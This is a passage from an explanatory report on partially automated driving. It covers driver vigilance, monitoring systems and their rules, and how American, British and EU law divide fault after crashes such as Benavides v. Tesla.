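The car may not brake for the lorry either. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford designed its cruise control to ignore vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving, because otherwise it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stationary car in conditions such as high speed at night.

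### Why watching is hard

The most familiar problem is that people supervising a system become less vigilant. In *L3 ALKS* (Seymour, 2022), Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, says people find it harder to stay vigilant while waiting for a problem than while doing all the driving themselves. Their minds can wander even when they understand the system's limits.

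Drivers can also lose track of the situation while still glancing at the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station. In the 30 seconds before the crash, he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The NTSB judged these glances too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard. The driver of a car ahead changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, though that car may have hidden it from the Ford until then.

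Trust grows as a system keeps working. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) warns that some drivers may develop a false sense of security over time. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years before a head-on crash in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he wrongly assumed that the system was on and bent down to pick up his phone. He had also lost awareness of whether he or the system was driving.

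There is less evidence that skills fade. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators lose manual skills they no longer practise. Sergio Savaresi, a professor of automatic control in Milan, told Seymour that engineers generally share this concern about drivers. They fear that someone who rarely drives will be like a newly licensed driver, but will have to take over in a critical situation. This is plausible, but Savaresi offered no measurements, and owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand on some journeys.

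### What Tesla drivers told researchers

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, examined how owners supervise these systems in everyday use. They analysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, after excluding four German-language interviews to avoid translation errors. Full Self-Driving Beta also made turns and drove on city streets. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

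The researchers applied the two conditions of meaningful human control. For tracking, they asked whether four safety features worked as Tesla described and whether drivers felt safe with them. For lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, more than 80% of mentions were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle they hadn't seen, while others described "phantom braking" when there was no obstacle. Another had to take over to avoid a piece of wood on the motorway.

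For tracing, the researchers compared the drivers' accounts with Tesla's instructions. The table shows how many drivers mentioned each theme.

| Tesla's requirement | What drivers mentioned |
|---|---|
| Keep hands on the wheel | Both hands (39), one hand (13), depends on the system in use (16) |
| Stay alert | Watching the surroundings (17), alertness on highways (7), depends on the system in use (26) |
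| Be ready to intervene | Control of the steering wheel (19), control of the pedals (10), depends on the system in use (28) |
| Keep responsibility | Agreed (19) |

Many people did not mention a given theme, so these numbers are not percentages of all drivers. For example, 19 agreed that they were responsible, but that does not mean 80 disagreed. One of the 19 expected to "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot.

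Drivers generally said they were less alert with Autopilot than with the Beta, so they gave better supervision to the system they trusted less. One was always ready to take over from the Beta but was less vigilant with Autopilot, and another trusted Autopilot more because it had made fewer mistakes.

Improving a system can make it less safe if its driver becomes less attentive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 1,000, so there is one crash every 100,000 miles. If an improved version makes a mistake every 1,000 miles but its more relaxed driver misses one in 50, there is a crash every 50,000 miles. An improvement still reduces crashes if it cuts the rate of mistakes by a larger factor than it raises the share the driver misses. Engineers therefore have to measure the driver's attention as well as the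 software's errors.

Some drivers instead reported feeling less tired and more aware of the traffic because the car handled the small steering corrections. Both accounts can be true, since a driver can use the spare attention to check the mirrors or look at the scenery.

The participants came mainly from online Tesla groups and described their own behaviour. Tesla had also chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores. The interviews may therefore understate how inattentive owners are in general.

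### Steering together or taking turns

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a car shares the steering affects how well people supervise it. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, used a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

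Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the automation's steering as a force on the wheel and can push against it. Under *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. If the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force (0.2 newton metres), the automation stopped steering, and it gradually resumed once the driver had eased off for a second.

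Each participant drove a 1.4-kilometre stretch of rural road nine times, once by hand and four times in each automated mode. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the driver had no pedals. The car had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. In every automated drive, it also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and would have hit the rider if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene when it was unsafe.

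| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 standard deviations shorter |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | 0.57 standard deviations lower |
| Smallest time to collision | 0.35 standard deviations longer |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 standard deviations higher |
| Steering conflict, steering reversals, smoothness, deviation from the car's planned path | No clear difference |

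Drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger safety margin in shared control than in traded control. The two largest differences need some caution because the researchers detected reactions and interventions differently in the two modes. In shared control they looked for the driver pushing against the car's steering force, and in traded control for the moment when the driver took over the steering. This problem does not affect the time to collision, but that difference is the smallest of the four.

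After each drive, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10. Under shared control, they reported more control, safety, and trust, as well as better cooperation and a better understanding of the car. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

George and colleagues had also predicted 15 links between driving behaviour and these ratings, but their results supported only one. The more the driver and car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car followed a fixed path and did not adapt to any driver. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels more like controlling the car. A driver's sense of control is therefore poor evidence of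 practical control.

Participants' comments help explain the ratings. Several disliked the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover in traded control. One felt less responsible when shared control forced them into a manoeuvre, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them physically disengaged from the wheel.

The study suggests that simply telling people beforehand that they are responsible makes them feel responsible, even in the mode where they reacted more slowly. This satisfies part of the tracing condition, but changing how the steering works may do more to help them prevent a crash.

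The experiment cannot show what happens after months of uneventful driving, because each drive lasted under two minutes and every automated drive contained a failure. The participants also came from a university community. But research on car owners is consistent with its results. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers are more inclined to take an active role when the system lets them steer along with it.

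### How cars monitor their drivers

The simplest driver monitoring uses a sensor that measures the force on the steering wheel. It can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking. Some Tesla owners in the interviews passed this check by resting the weight of one hand on the wheel, or by jiggling the wheel when a reminder appeared. Camera systems provide more information by tracking the driver's eyes and head, but Seymour notes that no technology could detect whether someone was thinking about the driving.

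If the driver seems inattentive, the car typically shows a visual reminder, then plays sounds, and then slows down. Some systems also lock the driver out of the automation for a time.

The rules on monitoring are still changing. According to EUR-Lex, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules was due to consider a proposed regulation on distraction warnings at its session of 10 to 13 March 2026. The forum adopted the regulation by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The regulation covers systems that detect when a driver has looked away for too long and warn them.

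Regulators are also considering whether to allow more hands-free driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises an April proposal that would let cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads omit reminders to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when a UN working party agreed on separate draft amendments, Norway welcomed their stricter driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving would bring assistance too close to automated driving. A driver could then easily mistake one for the other.

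A further proposal from May 2026 would let a look at the dashboard count as attention for no more than three seconds. It would also require a driver to look back for at least 0.2 seconds to count as visually re-engaged, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A glance of that length also resets the timer in Ford's system. Unless other provisions deal with repeated short glances, a car could meet this minimum and still classify a driver like the one in San Antonio as attentive.

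The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, to require systems that minimise driver disengagement and misuse. In Europe, the safety rating programme Euro NCAP already gives its top ratings only to cars that detect when the driver repeatedly glances away from the road.

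### What monitoring achieves

When the IIHS rated 14 partial driving automation systems in March 2024, none met all of its requirements for driver monitoring. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* says that Ford's systems came very close. They gave an immediate alert if the camera or the driver's face was covered, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera, and the Mercedes system had no driver-monitoring camera. According to Fortune (2024), BMW replied that its tests had found no clear advantage in switching on the camera for a system that requires hands on the wheel.

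Drivers also adapt to monitoring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies. One followed three groups using Volvo's Pilot Assist and found more distraction with the technology in all three. The other gave a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and recorded how often they triggered reminders, stronger warnings and lockouts. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. As the title suggests, drivers can learn how to avoid a system's warnings while still not watching the road.

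Even with these safeguards, partial automation has no clear safety benefit. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that it prevents collisions. The clearest evidence came from older BMW and Nissan models, so newer systems could perform better. The data also cover automation and drivers working together, so they can't show how much worse the record would be if drivers didn't monitor the system.

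### Evidence against the driver

A monitoring system can restore a driver's practical control if it regains their attention while they can still avoid the danger. If it warns them too late or not at all, it may still record what they did wrong.

In the San Antonio crash, the car warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he looked back at the road each time. But he then kept switching his gaze between the road and the screen, and each short glance at the road reset the timer. The system classified him as attentive for the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It saved his gaze data for those seconds and a photograph taken two seconds before impact. A claimant could use this record to show that the driver was hardly watching, and the driver could use it to show that the car gave him no reason to think he was doing anything wrong.

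In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, another driver using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. A photograph from the system's camera helped investigators establish that she was distracted. It shows her holding an object near the top of the steering wheel, but the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. A phone held there is in the driver's line of sight to the road, so the system could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

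Access to this evidence is also unequal. The NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve much of it, and could not even have established that BlueCruise was on without that help. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded whether the car detected the Honda saved no data about the crash. Investigators therefore had more evidence of what the driver had seen than of what the car had detected.

### Whether the duty is fair

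Manufacturers argue that the duty is fair because drivers know about and accept it. Before using Autopilot, a Tesla owner must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car. The drivers in the interviews and in the Delft experiment generally understood this. Drivers choose whether to switch the system on, and those who do can usually look at the road.

According to CarPro, Ford describes BlueCruise as comparable to many competitors' systems and points out that the NTSB found no defect in how it functioned. In Seymour's article, Uta Klawitter, a senior lawyer at Audi, argues more broadly that liability for automated cars should give both sides a reason to be careful.

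This argument is strong for the Philadelphia driver, who chose to drink, speed and use a phone, and could have avoided all three without unusual concentration. It is weaker for a sober driver who gradually stops paying attention, because agreeing to stay alert does not make a person able to do so for hours.

Consent also requires information. Ford's manual contains general warnings, but the NTSB found none specifically stating that cruise control will not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. A driver who read the whole manual could still expect the car to brake for the Honda. Marketing can also undermine the warnings. Carscoops reports that Tesla promoted Full Self-Driving as a "guardian angel" while sharing a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy, although the system still needs a driver who can take over at any time. The people in the stationary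 cars had not consented at all.

The evidence does not quite establish critics' further claim that most people cannot perform the duty. People can watch the road when they expect trouble, as users of Full Self-Driving Beta said they did, and the studies do not measure how many could keep watching through years in which the system drove reliably. But the studies do show that lapses are common enough for a manufacturer to expect them. A legal duty reduces harm only if it changes what people do, and a driver who has stopped noticing their own inattention is unlikely to respond to the threat of a lawsuit. The duty may still ensure that a victim can claim compensation, which is a good reason to keep civil liability, but not to treat every lapse as a crime.

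The manufacturer can do more about such lapses. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA has three pending investigations of BlueCruise, according to Shepardson. The recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so owners of existing cars would keep the same monitoring system and the same duty to watch the road.

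## How courts divide fault between driver and manufacturer

A person using driver assistance is legally the driver, but who pays after a crash also depends on what the court finds caused the harm. A careless driver and a badly designed car can both contribute, and most American states then let a jury divide the loss between driver and manufacturer by percentage.

### The claims an injured person can bring

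| Claim | Usual defendant | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Driver | Careless driving caused the harm |
| Manufacturing defect | Manufacturer | This particular car departed from its specifications |
| Design defect | Manufacturer | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, or the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect |
| Failure to warn | Manufacturer | Better instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
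| Misleading marketing | Manufacturer | False statements about the system led to the loss |

The three claims about defects belong to product liability, which in principle concerns the state of the product rather than how careful its maker was. Claims against drivers are far more common. Cassandra Burke Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) cites estimates of 5,000 to 12,000 resolved negligence claims a year against American drivers since 2000, compared with 50 to 200 product liability claims against car makers. Robertson, a law professor, expects the balance to shift as software does more of the driving.

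Software rarely has a manufacturing defect in the traditional sense, because every car of a model runs the same code. A design claim usually fits better, but it is expensive because the claimant needs experts to interpret code that the company may protect as a trade secret. Some states let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction, while others, such as Texas, generally require the claimant to identify what went wrong. If no better design was available when the company sold the car, the software may not count as defective, and the victim can be left with the loss even though it plainly failed.

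A system can also injure some people while making driving safer overall. Robertson quotes an industry observer who imagines that 90% of drivers supervise a system well and halve their risk, while 10% use it badly and double theirs. Average risk would then be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 of the ordinary level, a reduction of 35%. She thinks a court would be unlikely to find a design defect in a system that was significantly safer than a conventional car. But the usual test for a defect compares the design with a reasonable alternative, and better monitoring might have protected people from the careless 10% while keeping the benefit for everyone else.

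Customers can sue over a company's marketing before anyone is hurt. Robertson recommends that they sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company overstates what its system can do, so that the company pays for the exaggeration before a crash. The company will probably reply that its statements were "puffery", optimistic sales talk that courts do not treat as a promise. After a crash, such a claim is harder for a bystander, who did not buy the car or rely on the advertising.

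### Why a warning to stay attentive may not be enough

Manufacturers often argue that a driver who must constantly supervise the system is fully responsible when that supervision fails. Robertson thinks this argument is probably wrong under existing American law, and also unfair.

Courts assess a warning by how people can be expected to respond to it, and a manufacturer generally has to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. There is evidence that people lose vigilance when they supervise a reliable system, so a company can foresee that some customers will stop watching despite the warning. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the maker of a product whose users are likely to be inattentive has to adopt an available, reasonable safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Even if the manufacturer told the driver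 to stay alert, the design is therefore still at issue, for example whether the car should have monitored the driver better or refused to steer on unsuitable roads.

Robertson also objects to companies that encourage trust in their advertising and then cite the small print after a crash. She proposes that courts evaluate the driver and the car as one system, under the conditions in which people actually use it. This would address the weakness Elish found in autopilot certification.

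Her argument does not remove the driver's share of responsibility. It only prevents the warning from deciding the whole case.

### How comparative fault changes what people recover

Under comparative fault, the jury gives each party a percentage of the blame, and the court reduces damages accordingly. This replaced an older rule under which claimants who contributed at all to their own injuries recovered nothing.

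How much a driver who is partly at fault can recover from the manufacturer depends on the state. Suppose a driver suffers a loss of $10 million, and a jury finds the driver 67% at fault and the manufacturer 33%. In California, the driver would recover $3.3 million. In most states, the driver would recover nothing, because claimants who are mainly to blame lose their whole claim. According to Robertson, a claimant's negligence does not reduce a strict product liability claim in some states, including Nebraska and Montana, but it does in Iowa.

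If courts reduce the manufacturer's damages because of the driver's mistakes, the manufacturer has less reason to design against those mistakes. If courts do not, the manufacturer pays for carelessness it could only partly prevent, and may withdraw a feature that helps most people.

A bystander's damages are not reduced for any fault of their own, but the bystander may still be unable to collect the driver's share from the manufacturer. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. *Benavides v. Tesla* shows that this rule can greatly reduce what a manufacturer owes.

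### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from Boca Raton, about 100 miles away, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to an airline, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. It was dark, and he was on a two-lane country road that ended at a T-junction.

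The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, crossed the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

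McGee told the emergency operator he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew it was his job to respond to stop signs, but he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert.

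### The dispute over the accelerator

Tesla argued that McGee was driving manually, because pressing the accelerator had overridden the cruise control. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. On Tesla's account, McGee was pressing the accelerator while looking away from the road, and Autopilot could not have caused the crash.

The claimants replied that Autopilot was still on and steering. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged when a driver pressed the accelerator by up to 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether he had disabled automatic emergency braking. That system and the collision warning could both operate at up to 90 mph, but neither activated.

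Judge Beth Bloom left the jury to decide whether McGee had overridden the system, and this dispute affected which evidence the jury could see. An expert for Tesla had driven several cars towards a target vehicle with their driver assistance switched off, to show that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Switching it off was realistic if McGee had overridden the system, but otherwise the tests left out the technology the claimants were suing over. Bloom excluded a daytime test at 25 mph as too different from the crash, but admitted the night-time tests at about 60 mph.

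### What each side argued

In June 2025, Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation claims but let the design defect and failure-to-warn claims go to trial. Jonathan Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that she did not think McGee's admissions automatically made him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She allowed the failure-to-warn claim partly because drivers might find it hard to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

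The claimants said that Autopilot lacked three protections. Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, although the manual said its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. It monitored the driver through the steering wheel, not with a camera. And it did not brake for hazards outside the car's lane.

The claimants' most specific evidence was McGee's record. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he had ignored its attention warnings. He could restore it by stopping, shifting into park and then back into drive. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one chime away from a second that day. Alan Moore, an expert for the claimants, said that Tesla could have disabled the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts.

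Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone, arguing that any car can have a reckless driver and that no car available in 2019 would have stopped. Concessions by the claimants' two experts helped this argument. Moore accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. Mary Cummings thought Autopilot had made McGee complacent, but agreed it was speculative to say whether he would have used his phone without it.

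Despite these concessions, the record of strikeouts makes the claimants' case more plausible, because it shows that Tesla's own system had detected this driver repeatedly failing to pay attention. A driver who had lost access to Autopilot might not have reached down for so long, since drivers who drop their phones in ordinary cars have to keep steering while they look for them. The connection is probable at best, because nobody can rerun the journey with Autopilot disabled.

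The parties also focused on different periods. An expert for the claimants agreed that in the last five seconds, McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. During the three months before that, Tesla had more control over whether he could keep using Autopilot. A jury that divides fault has to compare these two kinds of practical control without a set formula.

### The verdict and the arithmetic

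In August 2025, the jury found that the defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the claimants for an undisclosed sum, so he was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault.

The jury valued the claimants' losses at $129 million. Tesla's part is 33% of that:

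$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

Tesla's share of the compensatory damages consists of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal. The other $86.43 million is McGee's share. The claimants cannot collect it from Tesla, and from McGee they receive only what he paid in the settlement.

The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to $242.57 million. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct instead of compensating for a loss, so McGee's 67% share of the fault does not reduce them. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and the division of fault affects only the rest.

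The jury could not award punitive damages for a defect alone. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the necessary conduct to criminal manslaughter. The claimants' evidence included public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Two days before the crash, he had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had heard such statements, so they are better evidence of the company's attitude than of what McGee believed.

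The case was unusual because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver. If a jury had divided fault the same way in one of those crashes, the driver's family would have recovered nothing in most states. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found for Tesla.

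### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds liability, they want it to remove or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive punitive awards deter useful innovation.

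Business groups argued more broadly against liability on the same day. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the missing protections were not standard in 2019, and that a company should not face greater liability for adding a helpful feature. A car without Autopilot would not have needed a camera to watch its driver. The brief also says that nobody needs a warning that speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone is dangerous.

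The argument about incentives has some merit, since a company that fears large verdicts might offer less assistance. But two of the three protections already existed in General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, which worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver. Failure to brake for a vehicle outside the lane is a weaker basis for liability, because such braking was harder to achieve and could have caused false alarms.

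The point about warnings depends on which danger is meant. Everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous, but it is less obvious that a car can keep steering and detect a parked vehicle, yet not brake for it because the driver's foot is on the accelerator. The message on McGee's screen covered part of this, but it appeared more than a minute before he needed it.

The size of the punitive award is also disputed. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied this cap to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would permit up to $387 million. The Chamber argues that the cap should apply only to Tesla's share, citing a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's Supreme Court used the amount left after the reduction for fault. It also argues that the US Constitution may allow no more than a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory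 damages here. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement set the same three-to-one limit.

| Possible result | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| One-to-one ratio | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
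| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |

The Chamber defends its reading with the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. Under the other reading, the company would pay $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The Chamber's reading also has an awkward result, because the more recklessly the driver behaved, the less a court could punish the manufacturer for the same design.

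Tesla's best precedent against any punitive damages is probably *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, stresses that the court relied on Tesla's compliance with industry standards and its repeated warnings. The Eleventh Circuit could accept this argument and still leave Tesla's 33% share of the fault in place, because a product can be defective even if its maker didn't behave outrageously.

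### The Mendoza settlement

Most cases against Tesla end before a jury assigns percentages of fault. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 mph, killing the car's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother Caleb. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the fire engine was blocking the lane while crews dealt with an earlier accident, and that Tesla settled the lawsuit over the death, avoiding a jury trial.

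The family's claim depended more on marketing than *Benavides* did. In May 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the allegation that Tesla had concealed information but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed. That claim could have made the name "Autopilot" and Musk's promises central to a trial.

In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). The terms are confidential, and the settlement sets no precedent for dividing fault between Tesla and a driver who trusted the name "Autopilot."

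### When the driver overrides the system

After a crash, the manufacturer can use evidence of an override to argue that the driver had taken control.

A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found in July 2026 that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. The NTSB investigates causes but does not decide who is liable.

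A driver who overrides the system contributes more, and more directly, to a crash than one who only supervises badly. For example, a driver who misses a hazard while pressing the accelerator has also caused the car's speed. If the car would have slowed down without that input, the software is harder to blame for the impact.

Overriding the software with the accelerator does not necessarily end a claim against the manufacturer. McGee pressed the pedal by no more than 20% while the software continued to steer, so a driver could easily think that the car was still monitoring for obstacles. The Katy driver pressed the pedal all the way, which makes that belief less plausible. But people sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, so a court could still ask whether the car should have detected an obvious mistake. The court would need evidence that a better design was available and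 would have prevented the crash.

### Who holds the data

As in the BlueCruise crashes, the manufacturer in *Benavides* had better access to the car's records than anyone else. The records contained evidence against both sides. They showed McGee's acceleration and strikeouts, and that the car had detected the Tahoe before hitting it.

The parties fought over access to this evidence. Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In its August 2025 motion, the company said Bloom had rejected the allegation that Tesla had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and complained that the claimants' lawyers had used the subject to inflame the jury. But in October 2025, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

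If the car's data had stayed missing, the jury would still have known from McGee's own admissions that he was looking for his phone, but it would have known much less about what the car had detected. It might well have assigned him a larger share of the fault. The party that holds the records can therefore influence how the jury divides fault.

### Why prosecutors charged the drivers

Criminal courts cannot divide guilt by percentage. They can convict both a driver and a company for the same death, but in two prominent American cases prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel.

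Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot when his Tesla left a motorway in Gardena, California, in December 2019. It ran a red light and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

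The law makes it easier to prosecute individuals than companies in such cases. Driving offences are written for drivers, and both defendants had a driver's duty to watch the road. Their failures happened seconds before the deaths and left physical evidence. To convict a company of a comparable offence, prosecutors in many states must show that a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Decisions about a car's design may involve dozens of people over several years, none of whom knew the full risk.

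These difficulties explain the pattern better than they justify it. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Both decisions made Herzberg's safety depend more on Vasquez's attention. Vasquez was still at fault for looking away, since the job was to watch the road, but Uber had much more control over what would happen if a safety driver looked away.

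The case against Tesla over the Gardena crash was weaker. Riad was an ordinary driver on a public road, and he had to stop at red lights whatever the car did. Prosecutors would have needed to prove that people at Tesla were criminally negligent in how they designed or sold Autopilot, and that their negligence caused the deaths.

Other countries make it easier to prosecute companies. Under French law, ordinary negligence that indirectly causes a death can be enough to convict a company, whereas an individual must have committed a more serious fault. This helps explain how the Paris court could convict Airbus and Air France over flight 447. In the American cases, the drivers pleaded guilty or no contest, so no jury decided how much the automation reduced their guilt. The automation may be one reason their sentences were light, but plea bargains and clean records can also lead to probation.

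### Britain's insurer pays first

Courts divide fault slowly, and the injured person may need money long before they finish. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore makes the insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident.

If an authorised car hit the stationary lorry while driving itself, the injured lorry driver would claim from the car's insurer. They would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not that its software was defective or that anyone was careless. The person in the car could also claim for their own injuries, although compulsory motor insurance does not normally cover a driver's injuries.

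After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from whoever would otherwise be liable, such as the manufacturer. The argument over code and data is then between two companies that can afford experts, and the victim does not have to wait for a court to decide whether the user or the software was at fault.

The insurer owes the user nothing if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when this was not appropriate. It may also refuse to pay the user for injuries that result from prohibited software changes, or from failing to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The lorry driver would still receive compensation in these cases.

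An insurer might decide that suing the manufacturer would cost more than it could recover. Policyholders would then pay for defective software through their premiums, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix it. The British regulator's power to withdraw an authorisation partly protects against this.

The rule does not cover driver assistance. If the car had only driver assistance, the lorry driver would have to show that the car's driver was negligent or that the car was defective. If the car's driver was looking at a phone, negligence would be easy to show, and their ordinary insurance would pay. The claim is harder if the driver was watching the road and the car swerved without warning. Like the immunity, the rule has no practical effect until the government authorises a car.

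### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Product Liability Directive*, adopted in October 2024, makes it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers than under the 1985 rules it replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date.

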